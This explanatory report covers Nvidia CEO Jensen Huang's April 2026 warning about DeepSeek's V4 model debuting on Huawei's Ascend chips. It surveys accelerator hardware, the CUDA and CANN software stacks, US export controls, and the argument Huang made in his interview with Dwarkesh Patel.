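# Jensen Huang's warning about DeepSeek V4 on Huawei's Ascend chips

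## The chips, software and export rules involved

On 15 April 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published *Jensen Huang*, an interview with the chief executive of the American chip designer Nvidia. Huang said it would be "a horrible outcome" for the United States if models from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, came out first on Huawei hardware. Nine days later DeepSeek released a new model, V4, with working software for Huawei's Ascend chips available the same day. Huang's remark is part of a dispute over whether American limits on chip sales protect the country's lead in AI or push Chinese developers towards a rival's products.

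Nvidia designs graphics processing units (GPUs), which began as chips for video games and became the usual hardware for AI. Other companies, chiefly TSMC in Taiwan, manufacture them. Huang co-founded Nvidia in 1993 and has led it since. Huawei, based in Shenzhen, is best known for telecoms equipment and phones, but it also designs AI chips. It launched its first Ascend chip in 2018, according to *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, a speech by Eric Xu (2025), one of its rotating chairmen. DeepSeek, based in Hangzhou, became famous in January 2025 with its reasoning model R1. Its models are open-weight, which means anyone can download the weights, the billions of numbers that make up a trained model, and run the model on their own hardware.

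### What an accelerator does

A language model produces text by repeatedly multiplying large tables of numbers, called matrices. An accelerator is a chip with thousands of small arithmetic units that do this work in parallel. Nvidia's GPUs and Huawei's Ascends, which Huawei calls NPUs (neural processing units), are both accelerators. In a 2026 report on Huawei's chips, the research institute Epoch AI describes an accelerator's two main parts. The logic die, a single piece of silicon, does the arithmetic. High-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory chips beside the die, stores the data and feeds it to the die.

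Developers use accelerators for training and inference. Training sets a model's weights by running vast amounts of text through it and correcting the weights a little each time. Inference runs the finished model to answer users. The chip first processes the whole prompt at once, which is called prefill, and then writes the answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, which is called decode.

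Arithmetic speed, memory bandwidth (the rate at which data moves between memory and die) or the links between chips can limit a system, depending on the job. Zuo, Lin and colleagues (2025) note in *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* that arithmetic usually limits training, while memory bandwidth often limits decode, the stage in which a model generates its output token by token. A rough calculation with DeepSeek's R1 shows why. R1 has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion for each token, because it is a mixture of experts, a design that sends each token through only a few of the model's many sub-networks. A hypothetical chip with enough memory to hold all of R1 at one byte per weight might have a bandwidth of 4 terabytes per second (TB/s) and a speed of 1 PFLOPS, a quadrillion operations per second. It would take about 9 milliseconds to fetch the 37 gigabytes needed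 for one token. The arithmetic, one multiplication and one addition per weight, would take 0.07 milliseconds, so the arithmetic units would be idle 99% of the time.

When the same chip processes a prompt of 4,000 tokens, the tokens together use nearly all the experts, so the chip fetches about 671 gigabytes, which takes 0.17 seconds. It uses each weight for many tokens, so the arithmetic takes 0.3 seconds and becomes the limit. In decode, operators narrow the gap between fetching and arithmetic time by answering many users at once, so that each fetch serves several of them.

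No single chip holds 671 gigabytes, so the model has to be split across many chips, and its speed depends partly on the links between them. Zuo and colleagues describe how DeepSeek served R1 and its sister model V3 on Nvidia's H800. For decode, it spread the model over 144 GPUs, with two specialised experts and one shared expert on each. The model sends every token to eight of 256 experts, most of them on other chips, and then collects the results, so slow links leave chips waiting for one another.

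### CUDA and CANN

The chips, the software that programs them and the tools built on top form a stack. Nvidia's software platform is CUDA. Huawei's counterpart is CANN, the Compute Architecture for Neural Networks, which Huawei began to open-source in 2025. Zuo and colleagues, most of whom work at Huawei, describe CANN's layers and compare its structure with CUDA's.

Nvidia's CUDA and Huawei's CANN both include a driver, which the computer's operating system uses to start the chip, allot its memory and queue its commands. A runtime above the driver loads and launches programs. Compilers translate code into the chip's instructions. Programmers write mostly in CUDA C++ for Nvidia's chips and Ascend C for Huawei's. CANN also includes a graph engine, which takes the whole chain of operations in a model, merges steps where it can and plans memory use.

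Kernel libraries contain small programs, called kernels, that each carry out one operation on an accelerator, such as multiplying two matrices. Nvidia's cuBLAS library has kernels for matrix multiplication, and Huawei's CANN has a package of ready-made operators. Separate communication libraries, Nvidia's NCCL and Huawei's HCCL, move data between chips when a model spans many of them.

Most AI researchers never work directly with these layers. They write models in PyTorch, an open-source framework that supports CUDA directly and Ascend chips through an adapter called torch_npu. Companies that serve a model to the public add an engine such as vLLM or SGLang. These open-source programs group users' requests into batches and call the kernels. *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026), an analysis for the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis, calls both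 engines fundamental to the field. In Huawei's *Ascend* (2025), the head of the company's Ascend business announced closer work with PyTorch, vLLM and Triton, a language for writing kernels.

To multiply two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices, a programmer can write the same single line of PyTorch for an Nvidia or an Ascend machine, but different software handles it. On an Nvidia machine, PyTorch passes the request to cuBLAS, which picks a kernel that suits the GPU. On an Ascend machine, torch_npu passes it to CANN's operators.

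Underneath, little carries over. At two bytes per number each matrix fills 34 megabytes, far more than the small buffers next to the arithmetic units can hold, so the kernel has to cut the matrices into tiles. With tiles of 128 by 128 numbers, each matrix becomes a grid of 32 by 32 tiles, and each tile of the result C is a sum of 32 products:

$$C_{ij} = \sum_{k=1}^{32} A_{ik} B_{kj}$$

A CUDA programmer can give each of the 1,024 result tiles to a block of threads, and the GPU's scheduler decides which threads run while others wait for data. Ascend C works as a pipeline, which *AscendCraft* (2026) divides into copying a tile in, computing, and copying the result out. The programmer has to manage this pipeline by hand. According to *AgenticCANN* (2026), that includes choosing tiles that fit the buffer, setting up queues so that the next tile arrives while the chip works on the current one,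 and inserting barriers so that no stage starts too early. Ascend chips also have separate cores for matrix work and for simpler number-by-number work. If the model then applies a function to every entry of C, the programmer must schedule the hand-over between the two kinds of core.

How much work it takes to move a model to Ascend therefore depends on how many of its operations CANN already covers. Zuo and colleagues call the porting of existing workloads "almost friction-free". Gao, Pan and colleagues (2026), who also work at Huawei, are less optimistic in *CANN Bench*. They write that each new family of models brings new variants of attention (the step that relates each token to earlier ones) and new ways of routing tokens to experts, which engineers must then adapt to Ascend. They think the list of operations is growing faster than people can write kernels by hand. The two accounts are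 compatible, because standard operations are easy to move but DeepSeek's models use many non-standard ones.

The number formats a chip supports can also force changes to a model. R1 uses FP8, an eight-bit format that the Ascend chips of the time did not support, so Zuo and colleagues converted the model to eight-bit whole numbers (INT8). They found its accuracy comparable to that of DeepSeek's own service on 16 benchmarks.

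Where a tuned kernel is missing, the software falls back on generic code, which may give the right answer but very slowly. A month after its release, V4 ran more than a hundred times faster on an accelerator from AMD, another American company, than it had at the start. Shan and colleagues attribute almost all of the gain to engineers replacing generic code with tuned kernels.

People in the industry call this extra work and lost performance lock-in. Huang told Patel that developers also have reason to stay with CUDA because they want their software to run on as many machines as possible, and several hundred million Nvidia GPUs are in use. Patel replied that the largest customers write their own kernels anyway. AI may be making the switch easier for everyone else, though it started at a disadvantage on Ascend, since *AgenticCANN* describes public CUDA code as abundant and Ascend C code as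 extremely scarce. Gao and colleagues cite a system called EvoKernel that, on its makers' own test, raised the share of correct kernels frontier models wrote for Huawei's chips from 11% to 83%.

### The Ascend chips beside Nvidia's

Huawei's main AI chip in 2025 was the Ascend 910C, which joins two identical logic dies in one package. In March 2025 Huawei launched a machine that links up to 384 of these chips so closely that they work as one computer. Huawei calls such a machine a SuperPoD in English, and its Chinese name is often translated as supernode. Xu put the machine's total speed at 300 PFLOPS, or about 780 TFLOPS (trillion operations per second) per chip. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei Ascend NPU roadmap examined* gives a similar figure of "up to 800" TFLOPS.

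For the next generation, the Ascend 950, Xu announced two chips with the same die but different memory. The 950PR, due in the first quarter of 2026, has cheaper, slower memory and is meant for prefill and recommendation systems. The 950DT, due in the fourth quarter, has faster memory for decode and training. Xu promised that both would deliver 1 PFLOPS in FP8 and 2 PFLOPS in the four-bit format FP4, with 2 TB/s links, 2.5 times as fast as the 910C's.

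Huawei's products fall somewhat short of what Xu announced in his speech. He had promised 144 gigabytes of memory for the 950DT, but Huawei's specifications for a cabinet of 64 such chips list 96 gigabytes each. The cabinet's total speed works out to 919 TFLOPS per chip in FP8, and Huawei's figures for an eight-chip server, the Atlas 650E, work out to 804. Glenn Lockwood's *Ascend 910*, a summary of Huawei's documents, explains that the figures vary because Huawei offers the 950DT with 36, 32 or 28 matrix cores and with either 144 or 96 gigabytes of memory. The 950PR also comes in two versions, and the smaller went on sale on 20 March 2026 in a card called the Atlas 350.

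Nvidia's product page lists H200 speeds twice as high as those in SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA H200 SXM* because Nvidia counts a shortcut that skips zeros in suitably prepared models. The table uses the lower, "dense" figures. For the B200, from Nvidia's later Blackwell generation, it halves the speeds in Alpha One Index's *AI Data Center GPU Specifications*, which appear to include the same shortcut. A would-be buyer who couldn't find a public datasheet for the H20, a slowed-down chip for China, asked for one on Nvidia's developer forum in *Do we have manual/datasheet for NVIDIA H20?* and was told to ask the sales team. The table's H20 figures come from TweakTown's *NVIDIA's tweaked H20 AI GPU enters mass production in Q2 2024*.

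| Chip | 16-bit speed (TFLOPS) | FP8 speed (TFLOPS) | Memory (GB) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Links, both directions (TB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Ascend 910C | about 800 | no FP8 | 128 | 3.2 | 0.8 |
| Huawei Ascend 950PR | 425–486 | 804–919 | 112–128 | 1.4–1.6 | 2.0 |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | 425–547 | 804–1,034 | 96–144 | 4.0 | 1.7–2.0 |
| Nvidia H20 | 148 | 296 | 96 | 4.0 | 0.9 |
| Nvidia H200 | 989 | 1,979 | 141 | 4.8 | 0.9 |
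| Nvidia B200 | 2,250 | 4,500 | 192 | 8.0 | 1.8 |

On paper, even the best 950DT has about half the FP8 speed of the H200, a chip from 2024, and less than a quarter of the B200's. In 16-bit arithmetic, the 950 is slower than its predecessor, the 910C. Its gains over the 910C come from number formats shorter than 16 bits and from faster links. The 950DT compares much better with the H20. The 96-gigabyte version has the same amount of memory as the H20 and does arithmetic roughly three times as fast.

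Comparisons with the H20 can mislead, however. According to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei unveils new Atlas 350 AI accelerator* (2026), Huawei claims the Atlas 350 has 2.87 times the H20's performance, based on its FP4 speed, but the H20 has no FP4 mode. In FP8, which both support, the Atlas 350 is 2.7 times as fast. Its memory bandwidth is little more than a third of the H20's, and bandwidth may matter more for decode.

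Epoch AI expects the real performance gap between Huawei's and Nvidia's chips to be wider than the difference in their specifications, because Huawei's CANN software is far less mature than Nvidia's CUDA and leaves more of the hardware idle.

### US export controls up to mid-April 2026

Export controls forbid certain sales abroad or require a licence for them. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the controls on chips. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) traces the controls on China from 2018, when the aim was mostly to restrict particular companies. The first Trump administration put Huawei on the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that American firms may supply only under licence. In May 2020 BIS also claimed control over chips that any factory in the world made for Huawei with American technology.

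In October 2022, BIS began restricting whole classes of technology, including advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them. Nvidia responded with slower chips for China that stayed under the limits, including the H800, which DeepSeek used. A rule of 25 October 2023 restricted those chips too, using limits based on total processing performance (speed multiplied by the number of bits in each value) and on that performance relative to the chip's area. Nvidia then designed the H20 to comply. Rules of 5 December 2024 extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking tools.

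The second Trump administration tightened the policy and then loosened it. In April 2025 it required a licence for the H20, which in practice stopped sales. On 13 May, BIS issued guidance that Huawei had developed its Ascend chips in violation of American controls and that using them would break those controls too. David Feith of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, dates the reversal on H20 sales to July. BIS formally approved the sales in August, on terms that gave the US government 15% of the proceeds.

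In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200 as well, in return for a 25% payment. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) describes how the administration implemented this. A proclamation of 14 January 2026 imposed a 25% import tariff on such chips, with broad exemptions for those that stay in the United States. Under a BIS rule of 15 January, the bureau reviews licence applications case by case instead of presuming it will refuse them, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips first. Gibson Dunn's *The Trump Administration's New Tariffs on and Export Licensing Requirements* (2026) also explains that chips made in Taiwan therefore have to enter the United States on their way to China. They incur the tariff when they do. This arrangement may be unlawful,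 because the Constitution bars taxes on exports and the export-control statute bars fees for licences.

Allowing H200 sales was a large concession. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* puts the chip's processing power at more than six times that of the H20, and the Institute for Progress, another think tank, finds that the H200 exceeds the control threshold almost tenfold. Nvidia still could not sell its Blackwell chips to China, as Trump had refused to allow even the B30A, a cut-down version. So when Huang spoke in April 2026, Nvidia could seek licences to sell Chinese customers the H20 and the H200, but not its best products.

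The controls on chipmaking tools limit what Huawei can offer instead. Washington negotiated with Japan and the Netherlands to align their controls with its own on chipmaking equipment, which includes the lithography machines that print circuit patterns onto silicon. Epoch AI estimates that SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, will not get past a 5-nanometre-class process before the end of the decade. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, compared with 224 million for the TSMC process used for Nvidia's next generation of chips.

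These limits help explain the odd figures in the table. A large die is more likely to contain a defect, especially on a less mature process. Epoch AI thinks that is why Huawei shrank each of the two logic dies from about 665 square millimetres in the 910C to about 400 in the 950, which leaves room for fewer arithmetic units. High-bandwidth memory is also scarce. Huawei describes the 950PR's memory as a low-cost form of high-bandwidth memory, but Epoch AI suspects it is closer to ordinary low-power memory and that Huawei is reserving true high-bandwidth memory for the 950DT.

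Xu conceded in the 2025 speech that mainland China would lag in chip manufacturing "for a relatively long time". Huawei responds by linking more chips together. SemiAnalysis estimates in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* that a 910C has a third of the performance of a Blackwell chip, but that the 384-chip supernode has almost twice the computing power of Nvidia's 72-chip rack.

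## How DeepSeek came to prepare V4 for Huawei chips, 2025 to April 2026

In January 2025, DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 set off a fall in technology shares that cut Nvidia's market value by nearly $600 billion, because investors feared that AI companies would need fewer of Nvidia's best chips. Huang said in February that investors had misunderstood, because reasoning models still need a great deal of computing power (Nolan, *Jensen Huang says investors got it wrong over DeepSeek stock selloff*, 2025).

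### The failed attempt to train a successor on Ascend chips

R1 also created work for Huawei. Xu said in his September 2025 speech that Huawei's cloud division had worked day and night to serve DeepSeek's fast-growing user base. From January to the end of April, Huawei's engineers worked to make the Ascend 910B and 910C run inference well enough for customers.

Chinese officials wanted DeepSeek to use Ascend chips in place of Nvidia's. The Financial Times reported in August 2025, citing three people, that DeepSeek had tried to train R1's successor, R2, on Ascends and had met "persistent technical issues", according to insideHPC's *DeepSeek Model Delay Forces Use of NVIDIA GPUs* (2025). Huawei engineers were on site, but the team could not complete a successful training run, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly delayed its latest AI model after technical issues*. DeepSeek went back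 to Nvidia chips for training and kept the Ascends for inference. Beijing had warned Chinese AI firms against Nvidia's H20 only days before the story appeared, according to Semafor's *DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei chip failure* (2025).

The Next Web's *Nvidia’s Huang warns DeepSeek running on Huawei chips would be ‘horrible’* attributes the failure to poor stability, which matters more in training than in inference. All the chips in a training run update one shared set of weights, so when one chip fails, the others usually have to stop and return to the last saved copy. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 Nvidia H800s. If each chip in a group of that size failed once every five years on average, one would fail about every 21 hours. If each failed twice a year, one would fail about every two hours, and the run might spend much of its time restarting. A chip that fails during inference interrupts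 only the users served by it and its neighbours. Training also needs extra kernels, because the system has to work backwards through the model to calculate how to change each weight.

An earlier report gave other reasons for the delay. In June 2025 The Information, an American technology news site, reported that US limits on the H20 were holding R2 back and that DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, was still unhappy with the model's performance. According to TechNode's (2025) summary of that report, DeepSeek had used 50,000 Nvidia Hopper GPUs for R1, including 30,000 H20s. Both accounts may be true, though both rely on unnamed sources. A lab short of Nvidia chips has more reason to try Ascends, and months of failed runs would leave it with a weaker model than it had hoped for.

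DeepSeek kept working with Chinese chips after this. On 21 August it released V3.1, which used a number format designed for Chinese chips that were about to reach the market, as Goldman reported in *China's DeepSeek quietly releases an open-source rival to GPT-5* (2025). The format was a type of FP8, which the 910C did not support but the 950 would. DeepSeek also continued to train some models on Ascends. The Information reported this around the end of August in *DeepSeek Opts for Huawei Chips to Train Some Models*, and Gülen (2025) explains in *DeepSeek shifts smaller AI to Huawei chips* that these were the smaller models.

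### Huawei opens CANN and sets out its roadmap

Xu said that DeepSeek's open models had brought new users to Ascend, and that those users sent Huawei many complaints and requests. In response, he announced at an industry meeting in Beijing on 5 August 2025, about a week before the news of the R2 failure, that Huawei would open CANN's source code. Huawei could give the software away because it planned to make its money in AI from hardware.

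For its compiler and virtual instruction set, Huawei promised to open only the interfaces. A virtual instruction set is an intermediate code that other software turns into instructions for a particular chip. Outsiders would be able to connect their own tools to the compiler, but not read or repair it. Xu said Huawei would open the version of CANN for the 910B and 910C by 31 December 2025, and later versions as it launched the chips they were for.

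China Daily contrasted this plan with CUDA, which it called a closed ecosystem. The contrast is fair for most of the layers, but Huawei's plan for the compiler resembles what Nvidia already does, documenting the interface while keeping the code private.

Open code is especially useful to a developer like DeepSeek, whose models keep introducing operations that no standard library covers. Its engineers can alter one of Huawei's kernels themselves instead of asking Huawei for a new one. DeepSeek's next model, V3.2-Exp, released on 29 September 2025, is an example. It used sparse attention, in which the model relates each token to a selection of the earlier tokens instead of all of them. At the end of a 100,000-token text, selecting 2,000 tokens makes that step about fifty times smaller, though choosing them also takes some computation.

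Huawei's CANN team published a recipe for running V3.2-Exp on Ascend chips, and developers of the Ascend version of vLLM posted steps for installing the custom operators, according to Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek’s new AI model debuts with support for China-native chips and CANN* (2025). Cambricon and Hygon, two other Chinese chip designers, also announced support. DeepSeek released kernels in CUDA and in TileLang, a language that can target more than one kind of chip, and recommended TileLang for research prototypes. It was adding support for Chinese chips while continuing to support Nvidia's.

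Chinese chips had already supported V3.2-Exp on its launch day, almost seven months before V4 came out. This contradicts TrendForce, a Taiwanese market-research firm, which described V4's release as the first time Chinese chips had collectively provided launch-day support. V3.2-Exp was easier to support, however, because it differed from its predecessor mainly in its attention mechanism.

On 18 September 2025, between the CANN announcement and the release of V3.2-Exp, Xu presented the roadmap for the Ascend 950. Besides the faster links and new number formats, he announced that programmers would be able to write code for a single thread and have the chip run many copies of it, as CUDA programmers already do. The 950 would also support the type of instructions that earlier Ascends had relied on, which process whole blocks of numbers at once.

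The 950 would also read memory in pieces of 128 bytes, down from 512 in its predecessors. Smaller reads waste less bandwidth when the data a program needs is scattered. If each useful item takes up 128 bytes and the items are far apart, a chip that has to fetch 512 bytes at a time wastes three quarters of its memory bandwidth. Sparse attention can cause such scattered reads, because the tokens it selects may come from anywhere in the text.

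The dates on the roadmap limited what DeepSeek could do with the new chips. The 950DT, the version for training, was not due until late 2026. A developer releasing a large model in the spring could prepare it to run on the 950PR, but could hardly have trained it on 950DTs unless Huawei had supplied them in bulk long before the launch. That left the 910 series for training on Ascend, and DeepSeek had failed to train R2 on those chips.

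For later years, Xu promised a new generation of chips about once a year, with double the computing power each time. He scheduled the Ascend 960 for late 2027 and the 970 for late 2028. The 970 is planned to deliver 4 PFLOPS in FP8, less than Nvidia's B200, which was already on sale when Xu spoke. To compensate, Huawei plans much larger supernodes. The Atlas 950, due in the fourth quarter of 2026, will connect up to 8,192 950DT chips.

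### What the press reported about V4 before its release

The first reports about V4's hardware were about Nvidia chips. On 10 December 2025 The Information reported that DeepSeek was developing its next major model on several thousand banned Blackwell chips. Six people said that buyers had installed the servers in countries where Nvidia may sell them, then taken them apart and sent the pieces to China. Nvidia called the story "farfetched" and said it had seen nothing to substantiate it.

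Huang had scoffed at talk of smuggling a week earlier, in a conversation that appears in *NVIDIA’s Jensen Huang on Securing American Leadership on AI* (2025), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. He said that one of Nvidia's data-centre machines weighs two tons and has a million and a half parts, and that smugglers would need enough of them to fill a football field. Neither point does much to weaken The Information's account, because the smugglers it describes moved the servers in pieces, and 3,600 chips, at 72 to a rack, make only 50 racks.

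On 23 February 2026 a senior Trump administration official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, probably at a data centre in Inner Mongolia. The official would not say how the government knew this or how DeepSeek had obtained the chips (*China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban*, Reuters, 2026). Nvidia declined to comment and DeepSeek did not respond.

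Reuters called this the US government's confirmation of the earlier story, but that is too strong a word for a claim by one unnamed official who offered no evidence and may have relied on the same people as The Information. The official expected DeepSeek to remove technical traces of American chips and say that it had trained the model on Huawei's. If that is right, outsiders could not tell from a lack of traces in the finished model whether DeepSeek had used American chips. The claim is plausible, since DeepSeek had returned to Nvidia chips after the R2 failure, but V4's launch did not confirm it. Huawei's and Cambricon's announcements that day dealt mainly with running the model and did not establish which chips DeepSeek had used to train it.

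Former officials saw the Blackwell story as a reason not to sell China advanced chips. Saif Khan, who worked on technology at the National Security Council under President Biden, told Reuters that DeepSeek's reliance on smuggled chips exposed a "massive shortfall" of Chinese ones. By that reasoning, selling China the H200 would be a lifeline. Huang and David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser at the time, argued that sales of advanced chips weaken Huawei's incentive to catch up. The two sides disagree about whether the immediate help that American chips give Chinese AI developers outweighs the business that Huawei loses to them.

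Two days after the official spoke, Reuters reported, citing two unnamed sources, that DeepSeek had not shown V4 to Nvidia or AMD but had given Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers a head start of several weeks to tune their software (*DeepSeek withholds latest AI model from US chipmakers including Nvidia, sources say*, 2026). AI developers usually share a major model with the big chipmakers before its release, so that it runs well on the hardware most people have.

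DeepSeek had worked closely with Nvidia before. In January 2026 John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, sent the Commerce Department a letter based on documents the committee had obtained. In those documents, Nvidia credited R1's performance on the H800 to an "optimized co-design of algorithms, frameworks and hardware", according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Worked to ‘Co-Design’ DeepSeek Model, US Lawmaker Says* (2026). Moolenaar accused Nvidia of having helped a company whose models the Chinese military now uses, according to the House Select Committee on China (2026). The letter gave both companies reason to avoid working closely again.

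Reuters could not determine why DeepSeek had left the American firms out. Ben Bajarin, who runs the research firm Creative Strategies, suspected that the Chinese government was trying to put American hardware at a disadvantage. He also thought the harm to Nvidia and AMD would be minimal, because few businesses run DeepSeek's models and AI coding tools have cut the work of tuning software from months to weeks.

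None of the companies confirmed the story to Reuters, but the launch is consistent with it. Huawei and Cambricon had working software on launch day, while AMD's chips at first ran V4 very slowly on generic code. But AMD's slow start could have had other causes, such as V4's unusual operations.

On 3 April 2026, The Information reported that V4 would be able to run on Huawei's latest chips. The report cited five people with direct knowledge of the orders, who said that Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent had ordered hundreds of thousands of Huawei's upcoming chips so that they could offer V4 to their customers. The same people said the price of the Ascend 950PR had risen by 20% in a few weeks.

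Two people close to DeepSeek told The Information that the company had spent months with Huawei and Cambricon rewriting parts of V4's underlying code and testing it, according to Reuters' *China's DeepSeek V4 model will run on Huawei chips* (2026). They said DeepSeek was preparing two more variants of V4 for Chinese chips. TrendForce's *Decoding DeepSeek V4* (2026), a round-up of mostly Chinese press reports from 7 April, adds that DeepSeek could have released the model sooner without this work.

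The central claim proved correct. Hours after the release on 24 April, Huawei said in a livestream that both the 950PR and the 950DT supported V4, according to Chow and Chen's *Huawei, DeepSeek strengthen China’s AI self-reliance with collaboration on V4 model*. Cambricon put its own code for the model on GitHub, a public site for sharing software. This confirms the collaboration, but not how long it lasted or how much code DeepSeek rewrote. V4 came in two versions, Pro and Flash, but these may not be the variants that The Information's sources had in mind.

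Other outlets made the claim stronger as they repeated it. The Information had written that V4 would be "able to run" on Huawei chips. The Decoder's headline, *Deepseek v4 will reportedly run entirely on Huawei chips*, ruled out Nvidia's. A model that can run on Ascends may run on Nvidia GPUs too, and DeepSeek may have trained it on either. Some details were also wrong. The Chinese reports that TrendForce collected gave V4 up to a trillion weights, but the larger version has 1.6 trillion.

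The Next Web pointed out in April that the Blackwell and Huawei reports do not contradict each other, since a developer can train a model on one kind of chip and run it on another. DeepSeek had settled on this approach after the R2 failure. According to one analysis in TrendForce's round-up, DeepSeek might become independent of CUDA if it managed both training and inference on Ascends within the next year or two.

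### Huang's argument before April 2026

Huang may have made much the same argument almost a year before the Dwarkesh interview. In spring 2025, soon after Washington had in effect stopped sales of the H20, he and other Nvidia executives met privately with members of the House Foreign Affairs Committee. A senior committee staffer told Reuters (2025) that they had discussed how limits on Nvidia might make Huawei's chips more competitive. The staffer said that if DeepSeek had trained R1 on Huawei chips, or if a later open Chinese model were highly optimised for them, the result might be "a global market demand for Huawei chips". These are the staffer's words, and Huang may have put it differently.

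Huang spoke more generally in public. At the CSIS event on 3 December 2025, he said that American and Chinese policy had together shut Nvidia out of China. He predicted that Chinese engineers, whom he counted as half of the world's AI researchers, would therefore build a complete stack of their own and export it as fast as they could. He expected a repeat of 5G, where Huawei grew in a protected home market of a billion phone users and then sold its equipment to countries in China's Belt and Road programme. He argued that other companies build on the technology of whoever arrives first and then find it hard to leave.

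Huang also said that China's semiconductor industry was doubling every year while the West's grew by 20 to 30%. If the Chinese industry started at a tenth of the Western industry's size and the Western one grew by 25% a year, the two would be the same size in about five years. He gave no source for the doubling, and an industry's size is a poor measure of how good its best chips are. In the same conversation, he said the United States was "generations ahead" on chips. He mentioned DeepSeek only in passing, saying that the contest was not about ChatGPT versus DeepSeek.

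Huang came closer to his April argument on 16 March 2026, after his keynote at GTC, Nvidia's annual conference. In Stratechery's *An Interview with Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang About Accelerated Computing* (2026), the interviewer asked whether China might build an ecosystem to rival CUDA. Huang answered that China contributes more open-source software than any other country, and he praised DeepSeek and two other Chinese model families, Kimi and Qwen. He said that because such models are open, they will spread to American industry, South-East Asia and Europe, and that if the world builds on American technology, the American stack "will be prepared to receive them". He had not made this link between the spread of models and the stack they run on at CSIS.

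Huang also said in the interview that China's resistance to Nvidia's chips did not surprise him, because China naturally wants its own stack to develop. This complicates his case, since looser American rules may then not be enough to keep Chinese developers on CUDA. The next day he told reporters that many Chinese customers had ordered the H200 and that Nvidia was restarting production, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang reveals chip sales in China* (2026). The Next Web reported that a month later China was still blocking imports of the chip and Nvidia had recorded no revenue from it there.

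On 15 April, Huang added a specific case, DeepSeek's models coming out first on Huawei hardware, and gave his verdict on it. The Information had described V4's preparation for Huawei's chips twelve days earlier, so the case was no longer hypothetical. It could also arise more easily than the danger in the staffer's 2025 version, which lay in how DeepSeek trained a model. A model can come out first on Huawei's chips even if its developer trained it on Nvidia's.

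## What Huang said on 15 April 2026 and how his argument works

Huang and Patel talked about Nvidia's business for almost an hour, then argued about export controls on China for about 37 minutes. During that argument, Huang used the phrase "horrible outcome" twice, about two different events. Patel said at the start that he had not made up his mind about selling chips to China. He likes to argue against his guests, and he had argued against the controls when he interviewed Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic and supports them.

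### From Claude Mythos to a "horrible outcome"

Patel began with Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had announced a few days earlier but had not released to the public because it was so good at finding security holes in software. Anthropic said the model had found thousands of serious holes, across every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, a system whose developers put security first. Patel asked whether it would threaten American security if Chinese companies or the Chinese government had the chips to train such a model and run millions of copies.

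Huang answered that Anthropic had trained Mythos on "fairly mundane capacity", which China has in abundance. He said that China makes 60% of the world's mainstream chips, employs half of the world's AI researchers and has plenty of energy. He argued that treating the country as an enemy was therefore unlikely to make anyone safer. He wanted American and Chinese researchers to talk to each other, and the two sides to agree on what not to use AI for.

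Huang then turned to defence. He said he expects companies to surround each capable AI agent with thousands of others that monitor it, and that the people who build those agents need open models, many of which come from China. This led him to tell Patel that developers everywhere should build on the American stack, so that Americans benefit from their advances. He said it would be "extremely foolish" to create two ecosystems, an open-source one that "only runs on a foreign tech stack" and a closed one that runs on the American stack. This was the first result he said he thought would be "a horrible outcome for the United States", and he had not yet mentioned DeepSeek or Huawei.

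The second came after Patel argued that China had about a tenth of America's computing power. Huang replied that most advances in AI had come from better algorithms, which made China's "army" of researchers its fundamental advantage. He gave DeepSeek as an example and said, "The day that DeepSeek comes out on Huawei first ..."

"On Huawei first" might mean that Huawei's software is ready before Nvidia's on launch day, or that DeepSeek designs the model around Huawei's chips and leaves others to adapt it. Patel asked why it would matter, since an open model can run on any accelerator. "Suppose it doesn't," Huang said. "Suppose it's optimized for Huawei." American hardware would then be at a disadvantage. So his main concern was which chips a model suits best, and the order of release matters mostly as a sign of that. He said nothing in this exchange about which chips DeepSeek would use for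 training.

Near the end, Patel asked Huang to admit that selling chips to China had a potential downside. Huang responded with his broadest prediction, about what would happen if the United States didn't sell them. He said it would give up the world's second-largest computing market, where Chinese chipmakers would gain scale and build their own ecosystem, and developers would optimise future models for that ecosystem. As AI spread to other countries, China's standards and its stack "will become superior to ours, because their models are open". He expected Americans to notice in a few years, when they tried to export their technology to India, the Middle East, Africa and South-East Asia.

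Neither man said "V4", "Ascend", "950", "CANN" or "catastrophe" in the interview. The only Huawei chip either of them named was the 910C, which Patel mentioned. Huang spoke of an unspecified future day. He very likely knew of The Information's report on V4, published twelve days earlier, but it is an inference that he had that model in mind.

### The argument in premises

Huang gave his argument in pieces, often in the middle of answering something else. In order, it runs like this:

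1. Chinese developers who cannot get Nvidia's chips build on Huawei's.
2. A model tuned for one kind of chip runs worse on others.
3. Chinese models are open, so people in other countries adopt them.
4. Buyers in those countries choose the hardware on which the models run best without extra work.
5. Huawei's stack therefore becomes the standard there, and developers write later models for it too.

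Huang concluded that Washington should let Nvidia compete in China. He told Patel that nobody was advocating "all or nothing". He argued that American companies should get the best chips first and in the largest numbers, including Vera Rubin, Nvidia's successor to Blackwell, and that Nvidia should also compete everywhere else.

Huang had earlier credited Nvidia's success to a similar loop, which he called a flywheel. In his account, the many machines that run CUDA attract developers, whose software attracts more buyers. He fears that Huawei will develop the same kind of loop.

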